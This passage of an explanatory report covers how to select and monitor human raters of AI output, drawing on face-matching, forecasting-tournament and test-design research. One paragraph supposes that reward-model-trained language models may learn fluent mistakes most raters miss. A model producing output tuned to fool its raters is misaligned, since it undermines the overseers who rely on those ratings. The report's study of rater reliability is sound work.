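| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 1.00 with three |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 0.97 with ten |
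| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 0.88 with ten |

Ten students together were less accurate than a typical examiner alone. The two studies are compatible because the students selected for the passport task were only slightly better than their classmates, while examiners were far better than students on Phillips and colleagues' difficult pairs. A test of 20 pairs leaves little room to measure further improvement, which makes the perfect scores less impressive.

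Combining one examiner with the best of four algorithms also gave a median AUC of 1.00, better than combining two examiners. That algorithm scored 0.96 alone. The oldest algorithm, about as good as a typical student, added nothing to an examiner's judgment. The four algorithms date from 2015 to 2017. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best current algorithms match faces more accurately than typical people do, and that a person who checks their answers can introduce errors.

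In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026), participants did the same matching task three times. Combining each participant's own answers improved accuracy, but combining answers from different people improved it more. Spreading the attempts over three weeks was no better than doing them in one session. *Wisdom of the social versus non-social crowd in face identification* (Jeckeln, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) found that pairs who decided together were no more accurate than the average of two people's separate answers.

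### Faces made by AI

Spotting AI-generated faces is closer to rating AI output, because the judge has to notice what is wrong with convincing model output. Being good at recognising faces helps somewhat. Dunn, White and colleagues, in *Too good to be true*, found that 36 super-recognisers beat a typical sample by 15%, but a more motivated comparison group by only 7%. AI faces tend to have unusually average proportions, and super-recognisers were more likely to judge such faces artificial. Gilbert's (2026) article for the university, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, reports that some members of the comparison group outperformed super-recognisers, and that people were confident whether or not they were accurate.

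Gray and colleagues used faces from a newer generator and got worse results. Their participants saw a real face beside an artificial one and had to pick the artificial one. Super-recognisers were right 54% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. Ordinary participants were right 42% of the time, significantly worse than guessing, because the artificial faces often looked more real to them than the photographs did.

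The researchers then gave new participants five minutes of training, which pointed out flaws such as a tooth in the exact centre of the mouth or an odd hairline and included ten practice questions with feedback. Trained super-recognisers scored 64% and trained ordinary participants 48%. The difference between the two groups' gains was small enough to be chance, so training did not close the gap. Trained participants also took longer to answer, so some of the improvement may have come from extra care. The training depends on visible flaws, which a better generator may not leave.

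Pooling judgements is less dependable here too. Gray and colleagues cite one study in which it improved the detection of AI faces and another in which it did not help typical observers. If each person is right only 42% of the time, and errors are independent and pairs equally difficult, a majority vote would lower accuracy to 38% with three people and 31% with nine.

### What could carry over to rating AI output

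The findings about measurement probably apply to raters, since they don't depend on anything special about faces. A sample of the work predicted later performance better than a general test did. A developer who needs people to check medical answers would probably learn more by testing candidates on medical answers with known errors than by giving them a reasoning test. Candidates should also have as much time per answer as they would in the real job, because the ranking of super-recognisers and examiners depended on the time they had.

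Very strict selection may be impractical on a large scale. NVIDIA used about 1,000 raters for HelpSteer2. If raters passed as rarely as the New South Wales police staff did, a company would have to test about 110,000 people to find that many under the strict rule, or about 31,000 under the weak one. Pooling the judgments of moderately good raters may be cheaper, unless the work is so hard that ordinary raters are close to guessing.

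It is less certain that there are "super-raters" who would excel at judging AI output in general. Face identification is a narrow skill that needs no subject knowledge, whereas the same rater may have to judge both computer code and legal advice. Raters can also look things up, so patience and research skills may matter more than quick perception. Even the face tests correlated only modestly with each other. A developer could look for a general skill by testing the same people in several subjects and seeing whether the same ones score highest each time.

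The results with AI faces are a reason for caution about pooling ratings. The generators in these experiments were trained to fool a second network that looked for fakes. Language models trained with a reward model may likewise learn to make mistakes that most raters miss. A larger panel would then repeat the mistake and make it look more certain. A screening test that includes fluent but wrong answers would show how many candidates accept them as correct.

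## What do forecasting tournaments show about finding skilled people?

In some ways, forecasting political events is more like checking an AI answer than matching faces is, because forecasters can do research, take their time and draw on whatever they know. In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for events such as elections or changes in the price of oil, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

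### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. An outcome counts as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of someone who thinks an event is 90% likely, and so 10% likely not to happen. If the event happens, the score is

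(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 2, and a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

Forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.42. Claiming certainty would worsen it to 0.60, because a wrong answer would then carry a 2-point penalty and the forecaster expects to be wrong 30% of the time.

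A good score requires calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It also requires resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. Resolution accounted for much of the best forecasters' advantage. It resembles d′, which measures how well a rater tells harmful responses from harmless ones.

Even good forecasters can do badly on a single question. In September 2011, forecasters had to estimate the chance that a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, which matched how often such clashes had happened before, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams had an average score of 1.44, worse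 than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

### How the Good Judgment Project chose superforecasters

That question came from a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 and sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Five university groups competed, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It started with 2,246 volunteers, who all had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests. In the first year, those who answered enough questions received $150, however accurate they were, and leaderboards showed the best scores.

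According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a season lasted about nine months and generally had more than 100 questions, although only 85 counted towards the scores in the first year. People who skipped a question received the median score on it, so they gained little by avoiding hard ones. At the end of each season, the project named the top 2% superforecasters. The first group was the best five people from each of 12 experimental conditions, and the project put these 60 people into five teams of 12.

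### Did the superforecasters keep their lead?

The table gives average Brier scores in the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | Forecasts made in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
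| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained people working alone were in the last week, when far more information was available.

People chosen for one year's results usually score closer to the average the next year, because some of them were lucky. As a group, the superforecasters did not fall back towards the average in either of the next two years, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015). Some individuals did, and Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

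Selection for stable skill doesn't fully explain the superforecasters' lasting lead, so something else probably helped them. Kokotajlo gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. If scores follow a normal curve, a top group would keep only 65% of its lead the next year, and about a quarter of the top 2% would be in the top 2% again. Atanasov and Himmelstein put the correlation between seasons lower, at about 0.45, which would mean an even larger expected loss.

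The top forecasters' working conditions changed as soon as the project chose them. They received a flattering title and joined teams of equally able people. They also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answering 95 questions compared with 61. The second-year experiment had no group of equally good forecasters who carried on as before, so it can't separate the effect of selection from the effects of elite teams and extra effort. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* raises the related objection that picking people by results also picks those who try hardest, and they might outperform others even if practice had taught them nothing. An employer may want diligent people, but volunteers who enjoy a contest may not be as diligent in routine paid work.

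The evidence about training and teamwork is better because the project assigned people to them largely at random. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence. Both training and teamwork improved Brier scores in both years. But in the first week trained teams scored 0.40 and superforecasters 0.25, so ordinary training and teamwork don't account for the superforecasters' lead.

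Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, question these benefits because the usual Brier score covers only the days on which someone had a forecast in place. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens. One person forecasts 70% on the first day, raises it to 95% for the last ten days, and averages 0.16. Another waits until the last ten days, forecasts 95% and gets a better score of 0.005. They propose a score that counts each day without a forecast as 0.5 and gives later days more weight. With weights that rise steadily, the early forecaster scores 0.15 and the late one 0.41.

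They applied such scores to 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from the tournament, and concluded that training and teamwork may not improve foresight in this sense. The question remains open, because Mellers and colleagues had found that both still helped after they accounted for when people first made a forecast and how often they updated it. Superforecasters do well on the new score, but this only weakly confirms their skill, since Schuler and colleagues recommend one version of the score partly because superforecasters do better on it.

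Tetlock (2016), in *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious*, roughly estimated how much each method improved forecasts. He set the simple average of regular forecasters at 100%, then added about 40 points for identifying superforecasters, 25 for better methods of combining forecasts, and 10 each for teamwork and training. He gave no calculation, and the 40 points may include some of the gains from elite teams and extra effort.

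### Track records and credentials

Atanasov and Himmelstein sort the possible signs of forecasting skill into five families: past accuracy, peer-based scores, behaviour, disposition and expertise. Peer-based scores, which compare forecasters with one another, can stand in for accuracy when outcomes are unknown. To test measures from all five families, they analysed 515 people who worked alone in the Good Judgment Project. They randomly split each person's questions in half and checked how well accuracy and behaviour on one half predicted accuracy on the other. The table reverses the sign of their correlations where necessary, so that a positive number always means better forecasts.

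| Family | Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
| Behaviour | Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Behaviour | Changing forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Disposition | Tests of reasoning and numeracy | 0.27 |
| Disposition | Questionnaire on open-mindedness | 0.10 |
| Disposition | Questionnaire on conscientiousness | −0.13 |
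| Expertise | Test of political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Expertise | Advanced degree | −0.01 |
| Expertise | Self-rated expertise on the topic | 0.00 |

The formula that Ramon and colleagues used for face tests can be used to estimate how much each selection method would improve accuracy. People in the top 2% on any measure average about 2.4 standard deviations above its mean. Choosing the top 2% by past accuracy should therefore produce a group about 1.8 standard deviations more accurate than average on new questions from the same period, or 1.1 if the correlation is only 0.45, as it was between seasons. Choosing them by reasoning tests would produce a group about 0.65 standard deviations more accurate than average, and choosing them by self-rated expertise would be no better than choosing at random.

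Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise were a poor guide to their skill, even though the ratings were consistent. Self-ratings on one half of the questions had a correlation of 0.97 with self-ratings on the other half. How often forecasters changed their estimates also predicted their accuracy better than their answers to a questionnaire about open-mindedness did.

Everyone in the project had at least a bachelor's degree, so the figure for advanced degrees shows only that further degrees did not help within an already educated group. In a later tournament, the correlation between education and accuracy was 0.13 among volunteers and 0.03 among people from Mechanical Turk. Reasoning ability predicted accuracy more consistently than education did. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence was a consistent predictor in that tournament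 too.

Close involvement with a subject doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a study in which doctors predicted whether treatments would work in clinical trials. Those who had worked on a trial were slightly less accurate about it than independent observers, though the difference could have been due to chance. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, more famous experts tended to be more overconfident.

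Superforecasters don't always beat specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

Once Atanasov and Himmelstein's statistical model included people's accuracy on half of the questions, adding intelligence tests, knowledge tests, degrees or self-ratings did not improve its predictions. Adding peer-based scores and updating habits still helped. The other measures are mainly useful for choosing people who don't have a track record yet.

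### A one-hour test

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a much quicker way to find good forecasters, a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. In a typical forecasting item, people give five increasing values for an uncertain quantity, which show which outcomes they think likely and how unsure they are (Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*). The forecasting questions can't be scored until the outcomes are known, so the full results aren't available when the test ends.

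Scores explain 75% of the variation in people's accuracy on a wide range of events, a correlation of about 0.87. This is higher than the 0.74 correlation between the two halves of a forecaster's own record, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and questions. People who properly use base rates (how often something happens in general) and sensibly revise probabilities given new evidence forecast more accurately, even compared with others of similar general intelligence.

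The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters identified in earlier tournaments. But only two-thirds of those superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the test. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 20 of them could become superforecasters. If the same proportion holds, a cut-off at the 75th percentile would keep 250 people, including about 13 of the 20.

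These results are hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.87. If the superforecasters were still in the top 2%, and the test-takers were typical of tournament entrants, nearly all the superforecasters should have passed the 75th percentile. Perhaps the test-takers were unusually able, or the superforecasters owed some of their earlier success to persistence and good teammates, which a one-hour test can't measure.

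The cut-off may suit an organisation that wants a large, competent group, since most people who pass will be good forecasters. Someone looking for a few exceptional people would do better to set a lower cut-off and then compare the candidates' track records.

### Combining forecasts

An accurate forecaster adds little to a group that already has the same information. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed in 2015 to weight people by their contribution to the group instead of their individual accuracy. A forecaster's contribution is the group's score without them minus its score with them, averaged over many questions.

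For example, suppose two events both happen. Forecasters A and B each gave the first a 90% chance and the second 50%, while C gave the first 50% and the second 90%. All three have the same average Brier score, 0.26. The average of their forecasts scores 0.189. Without C, the score would worsen to 0.26, so C's contribution is 0.071. Without A, it would improve to 0.18, so A's contribution is −0.009. A is as accurate as C, but A's forecasts duplicate B's. Atanasov and Himmelstein left contribution scores out of their own comparison because small choices in the calculation could greatly change the results.

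The Good Judgment Project also pushed its combined forecasts towards 0 or 1. Its method, in simplified form, was

log(P / (1 − P)) = a × average of log(p / (1 − p))

where p is each person's probability, P is the combined forecast and a is a number that the researchers estimated from earlier results. If everyone says 70% and a is 1.5, the combined forecast is 78%. The reason for the push is that each person may have different evidence. If several people each reach 70% for separate reasons, the group together has grounds to be more confident than any one of them. If they have all read the same article, the push only makes them overconfident. Tetlock therefore used a larger a for more diverse groups.

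Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that the project's best method beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%. The method pushed forecasts towards 0 or 1, but it also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had better records or put in more effort, so the push explains only part of the improvement.

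Small elite groups did better than much larger crowds. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's estimates that ordinary teams beat the average of a crowd by about 10%, prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and superforecaster teams beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. If each percentage is a reduction in the Brier score, the superforecaster teams' scores were roughly 40% to 50% lower than the crowd average. In the second year, each superforecaster team had 12 members, while the project assigned 375 people to each market.

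The project also beat a market of professional intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by 25% to 30%. Individual superforecasters don't always deserve the credit for such results, because much of the advantage may come from the method of combining forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* first credited one result to superforecasters, then attributed it to the project's best method of combining forecasts.

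Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that in forecasting, the skill of the people in the crowd may matter more than how their forecasts are collected or combined. Selection mattered less than pooling in the passport task, but it was also far less strict there. Superforecaster teams also pooled the knowledge of a dozen people, so their results show the value of a selected group rather than of a single top forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that several AI models now match superforecasters, but Good Judgment, in *Not So Fast*, objects that the human results used for comparison date from 2024.

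### Raters seldom learn the outcome

Tournament forecasters eventually learned what had happened and saw their own scores. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, note that people find it harder to learn when feedback is late, misleading or absent. Raters may never learn which of their judgments were wrong, just as passport officers seldom hear about the impostors they let through. Raters who hear only that others disagreed may come to share the others' mistakes.

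A developer can create a track record for raters by giving them items whose answers are already known, which should be much quicker than a tournament. At three minutes each, a rater could finish 100 comparisons in five hours. Spreading them over several weeks of ordinary work would also test whether the rater stays careful, which matters because persistence was part of the superforecasters' success. The developer could then show raters the correct answers and explain their mistakes, but would need new items for the next test.

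The Brier score could also show which raters know when they are guessing. A rater would choose the better response and say how likely that choice is to be correct. A wrong choice made with 90% confidence scores 1.62, but one with 60% confidence scores 0.72. Two raters with the same accuracy could then receive different scores, and the developer could send uncertain cases to someone else.

The results on self-rated expertise give labs reason for caution if they ask candidates what they are good at judging, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Applicants' answers about cultural groups may have been more accurate than forecasters' self-ratings, since people often know which communities they belong to. A lab could check the accuracy of such answers by testing applicants on the topics they name and on some they don't.

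Most of the evidence about superforecasters comes from questions on politics and economics. They are an obvious choice for judging AI forecasts, but they may have no special talent for other tasks, such as finding a bug in a program.

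## How should a qualifying test for raters be built?

A developer who needs people to find bugs can test candidates on programs whose bugs are known. This measures the skill more directly than a degree or a forecasting record does. But a test score only estimates how accurate someone will be at work, and a short test gives a rough estimate.

### How many questions?

If a rater would get a share p of all such questions right, the score on a random sample of n questions has a standard error of

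√(p(1 − p) / n)

On a 50-question test, the score of a rater with 80% accuracy has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. More than a third of such raters would score 74% or lower, or 86% or higher. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

Meta's test for Llama 2 raters had 31 questions and a pass mark of 27. A rater with 80% accuracy would pass such a test 23% of the time, and one with 90% accuracy would pass 81% of the time. The table compares this test with other designs that have about the same pass mark.

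| Rule for passing | Rater with 80% accuracy passes | Rater with 90% accuracy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 31 | 23% | 81% |
| 27 of 31, on two separate tests | 5% | 65% |
| 54 of 62 | 10% | 84% |
| 87 of 100 | 5% | 88% |
| 174 of 200 | under 1% | 93% |

Making candidates pass twice keeps out most of the weaker raters but also rejects a third of the better ones. Using the sum of the two scores instead rejects fewer good candidates.

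A second stage is better used to save time. Suppose everyone answers 31 questions, those who get at least 25 right answer another 69, and the developer accepts anyone who gets at least 87 of the 100 right. This accepts fewer than 5% of raters with 80% accuracy and 86% of those with 90% accuracy, almost the same rates as if everyone answered all 100. But 43% of the raters with 80% accuracy would stop after the first stage, as would 87% of those with 70% accuracy.

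When a larger share of applicants are weak, a larger share of those who pass will be too. If four applicants in five have 80% accuracy and the fifth has 90%, more than half of those who pass the 31-question test will be 80% raters. A 100-question test with a pass mark of 87 reduces that share to 18%. Retakes let more weak raters pass, since an 80% rater who can take three different 31-question tests has a 54% chance of passing at least one.

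### Adjusting for luck

Luck helped some of the Australian police staff to their excellent screening scores, so they did less well in the laboratory. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and they allow for it by shrinkage, which moves each score towards the group average:

estimate = group average + R × (score − group average)

R = variance of true accuracy / (variance of true accuracy + variance due to chance)

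Suppose candidates average 80% on a 50-question test and their scores have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, a variance of about 57. Chance accounts for about 32 of this (5.7 squared). The remaining 25 comes from differences in true accuracy, which therefore has a standard deviation of about 5 points. R is then 25/57, or 0.44, and the best estimate of true accuracy for someone who scored 90% is 84.4% (80 + 0.44 × 10). For the same score, the estimate would be 87.6% on a 200-question test and only 81.4% on a 10-question test.

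Shrinkage can change the order of candidates whose tests differed in length, but not of candidates who took the same test. With the same group, someone who got 85% on 200 questions is a better choice than someone who got 90% on ten. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated choosing among 31 workers who had each answered ten control questions. Penalising uncertain estimates of reliability produced a slightly smaller group of workers and slightly better results than ignoring the uncertainty.

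### Some questions reveal more than others

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes how the chance of a correct answer depends on both the person and the question. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the common two-parameter version:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A third parameter, c, allows for guessing and changes the chance of success to c + (1 − c) times the expression above. For a choice between two responses, c is 0.5.

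An average candidate (θ = 0) would get an easy comparison (b = −2, a = 1) right 94% of the time, and a better candidate (θ = 1) would get it right 98% of the time. On a harder comparison (b = 0.5, a = 2), they would be right 63% and 87% of the time. A developer would need about nine times as many easy comparisons as harder ones to tell the two apart equally well. Extremely hard comparisons are no use, because both candidates would be guessing.

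The Rasch model is a simpler version that gives every question the same discrimination. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* explains, the total score then holds all the test's information about a person's ability, so it doesn't matter which questions they got right.

### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test chooses each question based on how the candidate has done so far. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) applied this method to finding forecasters, treating whole tests of reasoning and numeracy as single questions. They first gave all the tests to a pilot group of 170 people to measure how easy each test was and how well it separated stronger candidates from weaker ones. From these results they calculated how much information each test gives about people of different abilities, in total and per minute.

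The choice of tests greatly affected the time needed. All the tests took about 103 minutes, and their average score correlated at 0.70 with forecasting accuracy. Six tests, chosen for information per minute, took 17 minutes and had a correlation of 0.61. Adding two more raised the time to 38 minutes and the correlation to 0.67. The statistical model's ability estimates did little better than the average score, with a correlation of 0.71. In a second study of 1,194 people, the correlation was about 0.67.

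Merkle and colleagues then replayed the results of 146 pilot participants as an adaptive test, using measurements from the second study. The procedure was:

1. Everyone starts with the test that is most informative about an average person.
2. The program estimates the person's ability from all the tests taken so far.
3. It gives the remaining test that should reveal most about someone of that ability, or most per minute.
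4. It repeats the last two steps until the tests run out.

After about an hour, further testing hardly improved the predictions. The program gave most people the tests in a similar order, so Merkle and colleagues suggest that one fixed order might work for everyone. In this case, most of the benefit came from dropping uninformative tests, and little came from tailoring the tests to each person.

Tailoring the questions to each candidate could be more useful for raters, because single questions can vary in difficulty more than whole tests do. Skilled candidates in particular need hard questions, and Setti and colleagues found that harder forecasting questions measured skilled forecasters better. Tailoring requires a large trial beforehand, and Merkle and colleagues considered even 170 people a small sample for this purpose. An adaptive test also gives its best questions to many candidates,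 which makes those questions more likely to leak.

### Separating severity from skill

When raters give scores instead of choosing between right and wrong answers, the many-facet Rasch model can separate their severity from the quality of the responses:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − λ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that a rater gives a response the score k. In this model, θ is the quality of the response, not a test-taker's ability. δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, such as accuracy or clarity, λ is the rater's severity, and τ_k is how hard it is to move up from score k − 1 to k. If θ − δ − τ_k = 1, a lenient rater (λ = −0.5) choosing between scores k − 1 and k gives the higher score 82% of the time, and a harsh rater (λ = 0.5) gives it 62% of the time.

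Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a version that also measures centrality, the habit of keeping to the middle of the scale. They applied it to 6,312 ratings of news summaries from 19 sources, including language models and human writers. On the raw scores, the best model was T5, which was trained without human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. Severe raters had scored one of these two models, and one of those raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

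The corrected ranking may not be the true one, because there was no answer key to check it against and many summaries had only one rater. The researchers also fitted the model to each source separately because they could not estimate a joint version, so the comparison depends on the separate scales being comparable. They call the work a proof of concept.

The method requires raters to score some of the same responses. If one rater scores only model A and another scores only model B, nobody can tell whether A is worse or its rater is harsher. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per response, with enough shared responses to link all the raters.

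Researchers also applied the model to AI judges in 2026. Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine of them on a scale built from the ratings of 11,143 people, and all nine labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median person did. Reversing the order of the questions significantly reduced this tendency in four of them. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted separate models to human raters and AI judges, so its results can be used to compare severity within each group but not between the two. The AI judge in *Judging the Judges*, however, matched a human expert's overall severity when marking English essays.

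How harshly a rater scores is easier to correct than a poor ability to tell better responses from worse ones. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays with trusted human marks were enough to remove most of the correctable error in AI judges. In the worst case, the share of essays that a judge wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%. The correction did not remove a judge's disagreements about particular essays. A developer could likewise keep a harsh human candidate who ranks responses well and adjust their scores.

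### Writing the questions and the key

A test built from samples of the real work needs plenty of difficult cases, in a mix that suits what the developer wants to measure. If a tenth of 50 red-team responses are harmful, the test contains only five harmful ones, and an 80% hit rate has a standard error of 18 points. With 25 harmful responses, the standard error is 8 points.

Good answer keys are expensive. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes one attempt to save money by automatically generating test questions from data already known to be correct. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter warn in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) that supposed gold standards are often biased and almost always contain errors.

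If a share e of the key is wrong at random, a rater with accuracy p on two-way questions will score on average

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a rater who is right 95% of the time scores 86% on average, and one who is right 80% of the time scores 74%. The errors shrink the gap between them from 15 points to 12 and put the better rater's average score just below Meta's pass mark.

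Errors in the answer key do more damage when candidates share them. Suppose the key to a 50-question test lists five fluent but false answers as correct. A candidate who gets every question right scores 90%. Another who is fooled by the same five answers, and gets 41 of the other 45 right, scores 92% with a true accuracy of 82%. The developer would choose the less accurate candidate, and a longer test with the same fault would make that mistake more certain.

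Item statistics can help find such errors. If the best candidates miss a question more often than the weakest do, someone should check its answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* applies this kind of check to benchmarks, using the answers of many existing models. The check can fail when most of the strong candidates share the misconception behind a wrong answer, so at least two specialists should write the key independently and record their evidence. They should drop questions on which they can't agree, unless the developer has a written policy that settles the matter. Once the test is in use, the questions and answers should stay secret, though secure testing programmes publish their general specifications, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*.

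### Checking raters during the work

Developers can check that raters stay careful after they qualify by hiding questions with known answers among the ordinary work. Workers should be unable to spot these questions, according to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021). *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb from research on numerical estimates that the number of hidden questions should be the square root of the number of labels each worker provides, which would be 20 in 400. The same paper warns that workers recognise and flag test questions if the developer keeps reusing a small pool.

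Twenty questions are enough to catch people who aren't trying, but too few to rank those who are. If the developer requires 14 correct answers on two-choice questions, 94% of people who guess will fail. Almost all raters who are right 90% of the time will pass, but so will 91% of those who are right 80% of the time.

A rater's accuracy can also change within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines a dataset in which 2,571 people each labelled 200 simple images, with 10 attention checks along the way. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but one person who got 8 of the 10 checks right improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for a long time, then declined in the second half before partly recovering. Ten checks can easily miss such a change. Even if the checks were as hard as the real work, someone whose accuracy had dropped to 80% would have a 38% chance of making at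 most one mistake on them.

Agreement between raters can fall over a long project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral, with options for mixed and unclear cases. Their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which may mean they were labelling without much thought.

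The students worked faster over time, but speed did not explain the fall in agreement. Agreement held steady when they first sped up and dropped most sharply after their pace had levelled off. It was lowest for tweets that the three had labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that coursework made the students spread out their later batches. There was no answer key, so nobody knows how much accuracy fell.

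Repeating old items can reveal changes in a rater's standards even when no right answer exists. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled passages from research papers, partly according to whether the writing annoyed them. Of 80 hidden repeats, one person gave the same label to 61 and the other to 67. One of them called 5.6% of the passages from 2026 annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. Sunkavalli found that re-marking a fixed set of 20 essays would detect four of the five changes in severity between versions of AI judges. Detecting the smallest change would take about 100 essays.

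### Raters who secretly use AI

If a rater uses a chatbot to pass a qualifying test, the test measures the chatbot's accuracy rather than the rater's. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same five-minute survey about drones to people on two crowdsourcing sites in 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using AI, mainly because these people had copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, but they could not confirm who had used it. All the participants had approval ratings above 98%, so a high rating was no safeguard.

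Ordinary attention checks are a weak defence against AI use because language models can pass them. Even so, only 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others, perhaps because they used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly on the rest. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell, but 29% of responses were of low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. On Prolific, they detected no AI use among 50 people they had asked not to use it. The difference from 8% could be chance, but the request is easy to make.

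For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, and 44 had noticed AI-written answers. Of the ten who had expected the problem but taken no precautions, half were unsure how to deal with it.

Most rating work produces only clicks, so detectors of AI-written text can't be used on it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose having a popular model label the same items and checking whether a rater's labels add information to the model's. Among items that the model labelled identically, a careful rater's label for an item should match another rater's label for that item more often than it matches another rater's label for a different item. If a rater only copies the model, the two rates should be the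 same. The method can identify people who copy or guess on some items, but not those who combine AI answers with their own judgment in more complicated ways.

If the test has an answer key, a simpler way to detect chatbot use is to include questions that popular chatbots get wrong. A candidate who makes the same mistakes as one chatbot deserves a closer look, though people can make those mistakes without having used it. The developer would have to keep replacing these questions as the models improve.

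## How can raters be scored when there is no answer key?

Qualifying tests and hidden questions depend on trusted answers. A developer that has none can still compare a rater's answers with the rater's own earlier answers or with other people's.

### Asking the same question twice

The simplest check is to show a rater the same pair of responses again later. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who pays attention to a share η of the comparisons and tosses a coin on the rest. Even an attentive rater may be undecided, so the model also turns a share δ of the carefully read pairs into guesses. The chance that the two answers match is

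P(same answer) = ½ + η(1 − δ) / 2

A rater with η = 0.8 and δ = 0.1 would give the same answer 86% of the time.

The usual alternative is to have an expert label some of the same comparisons. This is a weaker test of effort, because careful people often disagree about which response they prefer. Suppose careful raters agree with the expert on 65% of pairs, roughly as often as Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers, and make the same choice 95% of the time when shown a pair again. Someone who guesses on a fifth of the pairs would agree with the expert on 62% and repeat their own choice 86% of the time. Guessing lowers agreement with the expert by 3 points and self-consistency by 9, so a developer would need far fewer repeated pairs than expert-labeled ones to notice it.

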